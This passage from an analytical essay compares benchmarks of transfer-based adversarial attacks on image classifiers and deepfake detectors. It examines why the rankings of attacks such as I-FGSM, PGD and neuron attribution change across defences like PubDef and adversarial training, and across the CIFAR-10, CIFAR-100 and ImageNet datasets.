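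In TransferBench, Brau et al. compared 13 joint attacks, including CWA, and found even less benefit from elaborate methods. According to Eddoubi et al., averaging the surrogates' losses, without querying the target, matched or beat the more elaborate attacks. Brau et al. included both homogeneous and heterogeneous sets of surrogates, so the result doesn't depend on one group of networks. RAID's results for CWA at the two smaller budgets are an exception, but they concern two-way detectors, which may behave differently from classifiers with ten or a thousand classes.

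Eddoubi and colleagues did tune the step size of the simple attack in RAID, an advantage that I-FGSM lacks in most benchmarks. On a smaller set of images with a budget of 16/255, ten steps of about 2.6/255 gave 69.8% success, and ten steps of about 7.7/255 gave 78.7%. That gain of about nine points is larger than CWA's lead over tuned PGD at the same budget. The 2026 benchmark used steps of 1.6/255, smaller than any that Eddoubi and colleagues tried.

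## Why do the attacks differ less against a defended target?

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the 27 gradient-based attacks differ by up to 74 points on an undefended Inception-v3 but by only ten on an adversarially trained network. These ranges exclude OPS and DRA because they belong to other families of attack. The table compares Inception-v3 with the benchmark's five defences.

| Target | I-FGSM | Momentum PGD | Best gradient-based attack | Range, in points | OPS | DRA |
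|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 91.4% (MEF) | 73.7 | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 86.7% (MEF) | 80.8 | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 81.6% (MEF) | 39.3 | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 44.5% (PGN) | 35.8 | 88.9% | 75.3% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 43.5% (GAA) | 17.3 | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 49.7% (GRA) | 10.0 | 60.9% | 70.8% |

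The range of scores is narrow only for defences that stop most of the attacks. Scores vary even more against HGD, the denoiser from the 2017 contest, than against Inception-v3, because HGD stops I-FGSM but has little effect on MEF. I-FGSM has the lowest score among the gradient-based attacks on all six targets, so a narrow range doesn't by itself improve its rank.

### Subtracting the clean errors

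The benchmark's scores include each target's errors on clean images, and Wang and colleagues don't publish the clean error rate for the adversarially trained network. That rate is probably no higher than 38.4%, the lowest score of any untargeted attack on this network, because an attack is unlikely to correct more errors than it causes.

The table shows estimates of how many correctly labelled images each attack fools, first using a clean error of 38.4% and then a lower guess of 35%. Both estimates assume that images the network already got wrong stay wrong under attack.

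| Attack | Published score | If clean error is 38.4% | If clean error is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2% | 7% |
| Momentum PGD | 40.6% | 4% | 9% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 15% | 19% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 18% | 23% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 37% | 40% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 53% | 55% |

The gap between I-FGSM and GRA grows from 10 points to about 16, still far below the 74 points on Inception-v3. The relative difference is large, though, since GRA fools three to nine times as many images as I-FGSM, depending on the clean error. On Inception-v3, MEF's raw score is about five times I-FGSM's.

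This pattern is what one would expect from a target with small gradients. As before, a full-size sign step raises the target's loss by about ε · ‖g‖₁ · (2q − 1), where g is the target's gradient and q the weighted share of pixel values that move in the harmful direction. For attacks A and B,

difference in effect = 2ε · ‖g‖₁ · (q_A − q_B)

ratio of effects = (2q_A − 1) / (2q_B − 1)

Adversarial training makes ‖g‖₁ smaller, which shrinks the difference between two attacks' effects but doesn't change their ratio. An attack with q = 60% has twice the effect of one with q = 55%, whether or not the target was adversarially trained. The approximation only holds while the loss is close to linear, and a budget of 16/255 may well be too large for that.

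Clean errors have little effect on targeted success rates, because a network rarely gives a clean image the attacker's chosen label. On the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeds on at most 0.3% of images. L2T's success rate is 79.4% on Inception-v3 but 0.2% here. OPS succeeds on 45.2% of images, a higher rate than on any of the seven ordinary targets. That result is odd enough that someone should reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

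*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that some untargeted successes at 16/255 come from general damage to the picture. If that damage is similar for every attack, it raises all the scores together, much as clean errors do. The paper recommends a budget of 4/255. It also offers a second measure for robust targets, which divides an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate with full access to the target.

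### How many images separate the ranks

The benchmark uses 1,000 images, so each image counts for 0.1 percentage points. On the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM finishes last by one image. If it fooled the network on 16 more, it would rise from 27th place to 14th, the middle of the table. On Inception-v3, the same rise would take 345 more images.

Other rankings on this target are just as fragile. TI beats DI by three images on the adversarially trained network but trails it by 182 on Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues cite TI as an attack that performs differently on defences. Its results on DiffPure support this (32.3% to DI's 19.9%), but a three-image lead is too small to be evidence of it here.

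The top of the ranking is more reliable. Six attacks score between 46.4% and 49.7%, and the other 21 score 43.6% or less. All six combine gradients from several points near the current image, so that technique seems to help against this defence too. The order within the six is less certain. GRA, which also reduces the influence of gradients whose sign keeps changing, leads MEF by 21 images here, but MEF leads by 95 on Inception-v3.

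PGD's high rank against PubDef on CIFAR-10 could rest on similarly small gaps. But the gaps against PubDef aren't small at every budget. In TransferAttackEval's test at 16/255 on ImageNet, FIA's success rate was nearly double PGD's. Small gaps may therefore be due as much to a small budget as to the defence.

### The attacks that get through

OPS and DRA are the only untargeted attacks in the benchmark that exceed 50.5% on the adversarially trained network. OPS uses an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate but averages gradients over many noisy, transformed copies of the image. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate first, and the benchmark then attacks it with momentum PGD, the default for attacks that modify the surrogate.

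DRA therefore comes close to testing the surrogate alone. Momentum PGD scores 40.6% with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 70.8% with DRA's version of it. That 30-point gain is three times the gap between the best and worst gradient-based algorithms. OPS beats DRA on all seven ordinary targets but loses to it by 10 points on the adversarially trained network and by 16 on randomized smoothing. Against these two defences, a suitable surrogate helped more than the best algorithm.

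The same seems to be true of purifiers, defences that clean up an image before it reaches the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities* introduces PGDTransfer, which runs ordinary PGD steps through a surrogate purifier and averages the loss over the purifier's random choices. At only 4/255, it succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images across filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM used a surrogate with no purifier and fooled DiffPure on 8.7% of images at 16/255.

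The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PGDTransfer's surrogate and targets share a classifier and differ only in the purifier, which makes the attack easier. The paper argues, however, that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers.

### How far PubDef's training carried over

Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef only on PGD examples, so their results show whether a defence against one algorithm also works against others. The defence carried over well on the CIFAR datasets, where an attacker with every algorithm and surrogate gained less than two points over PGD on the training surrogates. It carried over less well on ImageNet, where new algorithms nearly doubled the damage, from 8.0 to 15.6 points, while new surrogates added only 2.0 points. The number of attempts doesn't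 explain this difference, because running 11 algorithms on three training surrogates gives at most 33 attacks, and running PGD on every surrogate gives 24.

These figures reflect only the strongest attack available, so the 7.6 points could come from one algorithm that got past the defence while the other nine did no better than PGD, or from several that got past it about equally well.

### Do the attacks push in the same directions?

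Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks occupy a small part of the space of possible changes. If so, a defender who trains on a few of them would also learn to resist most of the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change to it is a direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. The 264 attacks can span at most 264 of those dimensions however they work, so the idea is informative only if they cluster much more tightly than this limit requires.

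An invented example shows how this could make attacks look alike. Suppose two attacks share one direction and each also has one of its own. The first row of the table breaks PGD's change into these directions, and the second row does the same for the rival attack's change. The last two rows give the target's gradient along each direction before and after it trains on PGD.

| | Shared direction | PGD's own | Rival's own |
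|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rival | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Target's gradient before training | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Target's gradient after training | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An attack's effect on the loss is the sum of its changes to the input, each multiplied by the corresponding gradient. PGD raises the loss by 7.6 before training and 1.4 afterwards, while the rival raises it by 9.2 and then 2.0. The gap therefore falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the rival's relative lead grows because training did not affect the direction that only the rival uses.

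Cosine similarities among the CIFAR-10 attacks are evidence for shared directions. They were much higher within the two groups of adversarially trained surrogates (0.23 and 0.24) than among the ordinary ones (0.04). If every colour value moves by the full budget, two attacks with a similarity of 0.24 move 62% of the values in the same direction, compared with 52% at a similarity of 0.04.

In each adversarially trained group, about 15 directions held 90% of the variation, whereas 44 unrelated attacks of equal size would need 39. The first direction alone held about 20%, compared with roughly 2% for unrelated attacks. So the attacks do cluster, at least on the three images the team examined.

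But the groups are sets of surrogates, and each contains all 11 algorithms. A high average similarity could therefore mean that different algorithms produce similar changes, that similar surrogates do, or both. If all 11 algorithms produced the same change on a given surrogate, four surrogates would yield only four distinct changes, and three directions would account for all the variation among them. In the actual attacks, it took about 15 directions to account for 90% of the variation, so the algorithms don't all produce the same change.

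The average similarity of 0.04 among attacks on ordinary surrogates supports this. Those attacks use 12 surrogates, so only about 8% of pairs share one. Even if those pairs accounted for the whole average, their own similarity would be only about 0.5, unless attacks on different surrogates tend to oppose one another. At that similarity, two algorithms run on the same ordinary network would agree on the sign of about three quarters of the colour values, but one could easily still transfer better than the other. Comparing PGD with each of the other algorithms on the same surrogate would settle the question, but Sitawarin and colleagues report no such comparison.

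Shared directions also don't fully explain PubDef's resistance. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the low similarity among ordinary surrogates leaves PubDef's success against attacks from that group unexplained. Because similarity is symmetric, it also can't explain why training on an ℓ2 surrogate protected against the ℓ∞ group but not the reverse. They suggest that attacks from the ordinary and ℓ∞ groups are in some sense "subsets" of those from the ℓ2 and corruption-resistant groups. A version of PubDef trained on a single ℓ2 or corruption-resistant surrogate kept more than 55% accuracy under the strongest of all the attacks.

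PubDef might instead have become harder to fool with any kind of change to the image, as an adversarially trained network does. A test with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the target's predicted labels, suggests this happened to a limited extent. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average change of about 7/255 to fool the undefended network, 12/255 to fool PubDef and 39/255 to fool the adversarially trained network. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the undefended network needed the largest change, so the test is weak evidence there. On the CIFAR datasets, some of PubDef's resistance is probably general, but most of it seems specific to the kinds of change that transfer attacks make.

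### When the training attack changes

Sitawarin and colleagues tested no targets trained on attacks other than PGD. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) did vary the training attack in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They ran PGD, one-step FGSM and FPBA on five detectors within a budget of 9/255. FPBA is a more elaborate method designed to fool detectors of generated images by changing both pixels and frequencies.

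Against undefended detectors, PGD was the strongest in all four settings.

| Surrogate and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself, familiar dataset | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Another detector, familiar dataset | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| The target itself, new dataset | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Another detector, new dataset | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD leads by about 30 points in the second row, so its lead doesn't depend on a defence that narrows the differences between attacks. Its settings may have helped. PGD took steps of 4/255, and Serrano and colleagues set the number of steps at four after checking how many it needed to reach the limit of the budget. In the ImageNet benchmark, I-FGSM's ten small steps leave much more of the budget unused, and it ranks below FGSM.

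The team then retrained the detectors from scratch, with attacked images making up a fifth of the training set. The attacker computes each attack on an undefended detector with the same architecture as the target. The next table shows the success rates, averaged over the five detectors.

| Attack used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
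| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |

Whichever attack the team used to train the detectors ranked last against them. PGD was the strongest attack before this training and remained so when the team trained the detectors on either of the other two attacks, but it almost never succeeded against detectors trained on PGD. If PubDef's training had a similar effect, PGD would rank higher against a target trained on an attack other than PGD.

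The effect was probably larger here than for PubDef. An error rate of 0.1% on attacked images is lower than these detectors could have had on clean ones, given how imperfectly they separate real pictures from fake, so the retrained detectors must have been using the perturbation as a clue. With only two classes, an attack always pushes a real picture towards "fake" and a fake one towards "real", so a detector that recognises the perturbation can infer the correct class. PubDef shows no sign of this, since PGD lowered its accuracy on every dataset.

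Training on several surrogates, as PubDef did, made the defence carry over better. When the detectors trained on PGD examples from all five architectures, the average success rate of the three attacks from other detectors fell from 68.7% to 14.4%. Even if PGD never succeeded, FGSM and FPBA could have averaged at most about 22%, down from 58%. On the new dataset, the same training lowered the three-attack average only from 55.8% to 54.1%.

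Three attacks are too few to say much about where PGD ranks. PGD was designed to improve on one of them, the single-step FGSM, so FPBA is the only newer method it is compared with. The study omits momentum PGD, input augmentation and neuron attribution, which beat plain PGD in the ImageNet benchmarks. The four settings also aren't independent trials, because they use the same five detectors and three attacks. The retraining results are more useful than the ranking, because they show that the strongest of the three attacks can become the weakest, depending on which attack the defender trains on.

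## Why do rankings change between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet?

In the PubDef comparison, neuron attribution was the strongest of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and the weakest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. PGD and momentum PGD stayed among the best on all three. Sitawarin and colleagues list neuron attribution's change in rank among their "interesting observations" but don't explain it.

A complete explanation has to separate CIFAR-10 from both of the other datasets. The table compares the conditions.

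| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of neuron attribution | First | Last | Last |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Budget | Probably 8/255 | Probably 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Layer attacked | A quarter of the way in | A quarter of the way in | A quarter of the way in |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Surrogates trained on ℓ2 attacks | 4 of 24 | None | None |
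| PubDef's error on clean images | 3.9% | 23.8% | 21.4% |

The PubDef paper doesn't confirm the CIFAR budgets, so we assume the customary ones. If that is right, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share an image size, a budget and a layer rule, so none of these can explain the whole reversal. They could still explain why the attack did badly on ImageNet.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n attacks with no ties,

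ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. In this example with five attacks, neuron attribution falls from first to last, as it did in the PubDef comparison, and the other ranks are invented.

| Attack | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on CIFAR-100 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron attribution | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
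| D | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. By this measure the rankings are unrelated, although A, B, C and D keep the same order.

One such fall lowers the correlation less when more attacks are ranked. If all the others keep their order, the formula reduces to 1 − 6/(n + 1) for n attacks, which gives 0.5 for 11. The CIFAR-10 ranking in the PubDef comparison therefore can't have a correlation above 0.5 with either of the other two, even if the remaining ten attacks are in the same order. Anyone who reports such a correlation should also report it without the attack that moved most.

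### An older test on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li and colleagues tested I-FGSM, ILA and their own attack, ILA++, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ILA starts from the result of I-FGSM and pushes the surrogate's middle-layer features further in the direction I-FGSM moved them. ILA++ combines the directions from all of I-FGSM's steps. The table gives average success rates on four CIFAR-100 target models and ten ImageNet target models.

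| Dataset and budget | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, about 8/255 | 43.1% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, about 8/255 | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100, about 13/255 | 59.9% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet, about 13/255 | 41.1% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, about 26/255 | 70.7% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet, about 26/255 | 55.3% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

The rank correlation is 1 at every budget, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two random orders of three attacks match one time in six. The results at the three budgets also come from the same networks, so they aren't independent tests.

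At the smallest perturbation budget, ILA, a feature attack, beat I-FGSM by 34 points on CIFAR-100 and by 31 on ImageNet. So small images and 100 classes don't make feature attacks weak in general, at least against ordinary targets and with a carefully chosen layer.

Plain I-FGSM transferred better on CIFAR-100 as Li and colleagues added steps, whereas other teams found that extra steps hurt transfer on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from Li and colleagues' step size of 1/255, because a run needed about eight steps to reach the perturbation limit. Plain attacks may also overfit less on CIFAR-100, which would help explain why PGD came closest to the strongest attack on that dataset.

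### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; updated 2025) tested 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It used four surrogates and nine targets on CIFAR-10, and five surrogates and 17 targets on ImageNet. The untargeted attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, on both datasets.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best untargeted attack was SIA, which applies a different transformation to each part of the image. Neuron attribution was the best of the three feature attacks, ahead of ILA and FIA. Even within ImageNet, the order depended on how the experiment limited the change to the image. Among attacks that alter the optimisation, PGN was best when the limit applied to each pixel value, but VT did better when it applied to the overall size of the change.

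Zheng and colleagues discuss only the ImageNet ranking in their paper and publish the CIFAR-10 results on an online leaderboard. To test whether their results generalise across datasets, they compare five random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks kept the same order, and their success rates barely changed. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to cause large changes in rank, but the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on CIFAR-10.

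The leaderboard's scores would allow a rank correlation across at most 28 attacks, because Zheng and colleagues found no official CIFAR-10 code for DRA and IAA. Even if one of those 28 attacks fell from first to last, the correlation could still be as high as 0.79. The CIFAR-10 scores also omit DRA, which was the strongest on ImageNet among attacks that modify the surrogate.

A correlation of this kind would also compare attacks that share a name but not their settings. Zheng and colleagues adjusted several of them to the dataset:

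| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size to which DI enlarges the image | 40 pixels | 299 pixels |
| TI kernel | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
| Brightness copies in SI | 3 | 5 |
| Brightness of SI's darkest copy | 44% | 6% |
| Gradients per step in Admix | 9 | 15 |
| Layer for neuron attribution in VGG-19 | 7th block | 10th block |
| Layer for neuron attribution in ResNet-50 | End of the second stage | End of the second stage |

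These adjustments are sensible, since an attacker would make them too. But if Admix drops a few places on CIFAR-10, the cause could be its smaller number of copies rather than the images.

### The layer a quarter of the way in

Ten of the 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates, including ResNet-20, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, have CIFAR-100 counterparts of the same design. The quarter-depth rule selects much the same layer in both versions of these networks, yet neuron attribution ranked first on one dataset and last on the other.

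The same layer could still suit one dataset better than another. In VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional blocks, the fourth block is a quarter of the way in. Zheng and colleagues attack the seventh block on CIFAR-10 and the tenth on ImageNet, so the rule may have weakened the attack more on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, however, they use the same layer on both datasets, and for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet they attack the third of 12 blocks, which is a quarter of the way in.

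Li and colleagues tested how much a bad layer can weaken ILA and ILA++ by trying each of the first 13 layers of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, and the blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Even with the worst layer, the attacks beat plain I-FGSM on the targets they plotted. Neuron attribution is more vulnerable to a bad layer, because it depends on that layer for its direction, while ILA follows a direction that I-FGSM has already found. Still, the result makes it less likely that the choice of layer alone explains why neuron attribution ranked behind all ten other attacks.

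### Feature attacks need room

Zheng and colleagues also varied the budget on ImageNet from 0.01 to 0.08, or roughly 3/255 to 20/255. As the budget grew, most attacks improved at about the same rate. But neuron attribution, FIA, DRA and IAA did very well with a large budget and lost more than the others with a small one.

Their explanation is that these four attacks are designed to make the picture stop looking like its class, which takes more change than raising the loss. One of their examples is a photograph of a dam. At 0.01, LGV changed the label to "groyne", a barrier built out from a shore. With the four attacks, the network's attention stayed on the dam and the label was still correct. At 0.04, they shifted its attention away from the dam. The curves show the same pattern across the test set.

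The finding helps explain the result on ImageNet, where the PubDef paper used a budget of only 4/255. Neuron attribution did far better against PubDef in TransferAttackEval, which allowed 16/255 but also used a different layer and surrogate.

A smaller budget is also unlikely to put neuron attribution behind PGD on its own. Against ordinary targets in TransferAttackEval, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 only reduced neuron attribution's lead over PGD from 29 points to 26. Halving it again would have to erase the remaining 26 points. That might happen if the attack also used an unsuitable layer and the target was trained to resist small changes.

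On CIFAR-100 the explanation fails unless that experiment used a smaller budget than the one on CIFAR-10. Publishing both budgets would settle this.

### What changes in a smaller image

A 224×224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a 32×32 one, and the attacker may change each of them by the full budget. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 by repeating pixels turns each original pixel into a block of 49. An attacker who works on the small image has to change the whole block by the same amount, while one who works on the large image can change each pixel separately.

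An attacker can make every change to the larger image that is possible on the smaller one, and many more. For example, if 30 pixels in the block have a gradient of +1 and 19 have a gradient of −1, moving the whole block by ε raises the loss by 11ε, while moving each pixel by ε in its own best direction raises it by 49ε.

Zheng and colleagues make the same argument geometrically, saying that a restricted attack must move an image further before its label changes. They tested this by resizing ImageNet images to seven sizes between 32 and 400 pixels while keeping the budget at 0.03. Because classifiers make more errors on shrunken images even without an attack, the team measured transfer attacks only by how much they raised the error rate. All the attacks did considerably worse on small images.

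Because this test gives small images to a network trained on large ones, it doesn't separate the effect of small size from that of unfamiliar size. CIFAR networks are trained on 32-pixel images, so they may behave differently. The discussion is also about the attacks' shared decline in success rather than changes in their ranking, and a decline that affected every attack equally would not change the ranking.

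There is a specific reason for some attacks to depend on image size. DI's original settings place a 299-pixel image at a random size and position on a 330-pixel background, which allows 11,439 versions of the image. Scaling these settings down to a 32-pixel image and a 35-pixel background leaves only 29. A 40-pixel background, in line with the BlackboxBench setting, allows 284.

The difference is smaller than the raw counts suggest, because many of the 11,439 versions are almost identical. A one-pixel shift is 0.3% of the width of a 299-pixel image but 3% of the width of a 32-pixel image. DI therefore has fewer versions to draw from on CIFAR, but neighbouring versions differ more. We would need experiments to tell whether that helps or hurts transfer.

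TI, which blurs the gradient, could suffer more. Its original kernel for defended targets is 15 pixels wide, which is 5% of the width of a 299-pixel image but 47% of a 32-pixel one. On the smaller image, a blur that wide would erase most of the gradient's detail about where to change the image. The 3-pixel kernel in BlackboxBench is more reasonable for CIFAR-10, though it still covers about 9% of the image's width. Sitawarin and colleagues don't give their kernel size, so TI's results against PubDef on the CIFAR datasets may reflect a poorly chosen one.

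Neuron attribution doesn't resize or shift the image, so image size wouldn't affect it directly, but its rank could still change if augmentation attacks moved above or below it. Image size also doesn't cleanly separate the datasets, because the surrogates for CIFAR-10 include a vision transformer that has to enlarge each image to 224 pixels before classifying it.

Someone could test the effect directly by training the same network on ImageNet pictures at 32, 64 and 224 pixels, then running DI and TI at each size, once with their original settings and once with settings scaled to the image.

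### Ten classes or a hundred

CIFAR-10 has fewer classes than the other two datasets, and the photograph of the dam illustrates how this might matter. Suppose a network gives "dam" a score of 8, with 6 coming from features that a groyne shares, such as water and concrete, and 2 from features specific to dams. It gives "groyne" a score of 7 and "bubble" a score of 3.

An attack on the final loss can directly reduce the difference between the "dam" and "groyne" scores, and it changes the label once it has reduced the dam's own features by more than 1. A feature attack that mostly suppresses the largest contributor lowers both scores together, so "dam" stays ahead of "groyne". The label changes only when the shared features have fallen by more than 5, which leaves "bubble" with the highest score. Without a "groyne" class, both attacks would have to close the same gap of 5.

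ImageNet has many closely related classes, and CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 sets of five, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. CIFAR-10 has some similar pairs, such as cats and dogs, but far fewer. Feature attacks might therefore be at less of a disadvantage on CIFAR-10, especially when the budget is small.

This is conjecture, and the feature attacks' success elsewhere limits how much it can explain. ILA worked well on CIFAR-100, and neuron attribution did well on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with larger budgets. CIFAR-100 allows an unusually clean test because each image has both a label from 100 classes and one from 20 broader groups. Someone could train one PubDef network on the classes and another on the groups, each with surrogates trained on the same labels, and see whether neuron attribution ranks higher on the second.

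The surrogate also makes more mistakes on the datasets with more classes. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues report that their copies of VGG-19 mislabel about 7% of test images on CIFAR-10, 28% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. Neuron attribution identifies the features that support the correct label, but the surrogate may hardly have used those features on an image it mislabels. The attack's inventors avoided this problem by testing on images that their models classified almost perfectly.

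The effect may be small, because many of the images that a surrogate mislabels are probably hard for PubDef too, and images that the target already mislabels don't count as successes for an attack. Scoring each attack only on images that both networks label correctly would show how large the effect is.

### The missing group of surrogates

Only the CIFAR-10 experiment included surrogates trained on ℓ2 attacks. If neuron attribution worked especially well on those four surrogates, it could have come first on CIFAR-10 for a reason unrelated to the images. Its usefulness did vary between surrogates in TA-Bench.

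If the ranking averages over surrogates, an attack would need a fairly large lead on the four ℓ2 networks to overtake a rival that does better on the rest. Neuron attribution ran on 23 of the 24 CIFAR-10 surrogates, which leaves 19 others. An attack that trailed by half a point on those 19 would need to lead by about 2.4 points on the four to make up the difference. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by roughly 7.5 points across all the attacks, so a lead of that size is possible.

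The absence of the ℓ2 group also changed the defence being attacked. PubDef was trained with an ℓ2 surrogate on CIFAR-10, where it was much weaker without one, but it was trained without an ℓ2 surrogate on the other datasets. The resulting defences may well have different weak spots.

The mix of surrogates matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Sitawarin and colleagues trained 30 versions of PubDef on randomly chosen surrogates and another 30 on one random surrogate from every group. Including every group raised average accuracy under the strongest attack from 62.9% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 44.0% to 44.2% on CIFAR-100. This is partly because a random choice is more likely to miss a group on CIFAR-10.

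The remaining surrogates also differ. CIFAR-10 had four networks in the group trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and CIFAR-100 had six. The name of at least one network in CIFAR-100's corruption-resistant group also indicates ℓ∞ training. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transfer much better between networks trained in the same way. Under DI, for example, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt rather than the ordinary ResNet-50. Changing the mix of surrogates could therefore affect which attacks do well, even if the architectures stay the same.

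A simple check would be to rank the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 again from the existing results, leaving out the four ℓ2 surrogates. If neuron attribution still ranked first, those surrogates wouldn't be the reason. The target, PubDef, would still have been trained with an ℓ2 network, so a second check would use a version trained without one.

### How much of a lead there was

Ranking first on CIFAR-10 may also mean very little. When each attack uses its best surrogate, PGD is 1.7 points behind the strongest attack, so neuron attribution can't have beaten it by more than that.

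Small changes in PubDef's training change its accuracy by similar amounts. For example, using eight attacked versions of each training image instead of four raised it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. If luck alone decided the attacks' order, neuron attribution would have had a one in 11 chance of coming first. PGD and momentum PGD did consistently well, which suggests that the order isn't all luck, but an attack of middling strength could still have come first by luck.

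The evidence is strongest for ImageNet, where neuron attribution probably did poorly mainly because the perturbation budget was small and the layer was untuned. Attacking the same PubDef network at 4/255 and 16/255, using both the early layer and a tuned one at each budget, would separate the two effects. The differences between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings seem more likely to come from the mix of surrogates and the closeness of the CIFAR-10 scores than from the number of classes, but there is no direct evidence for any of the three.
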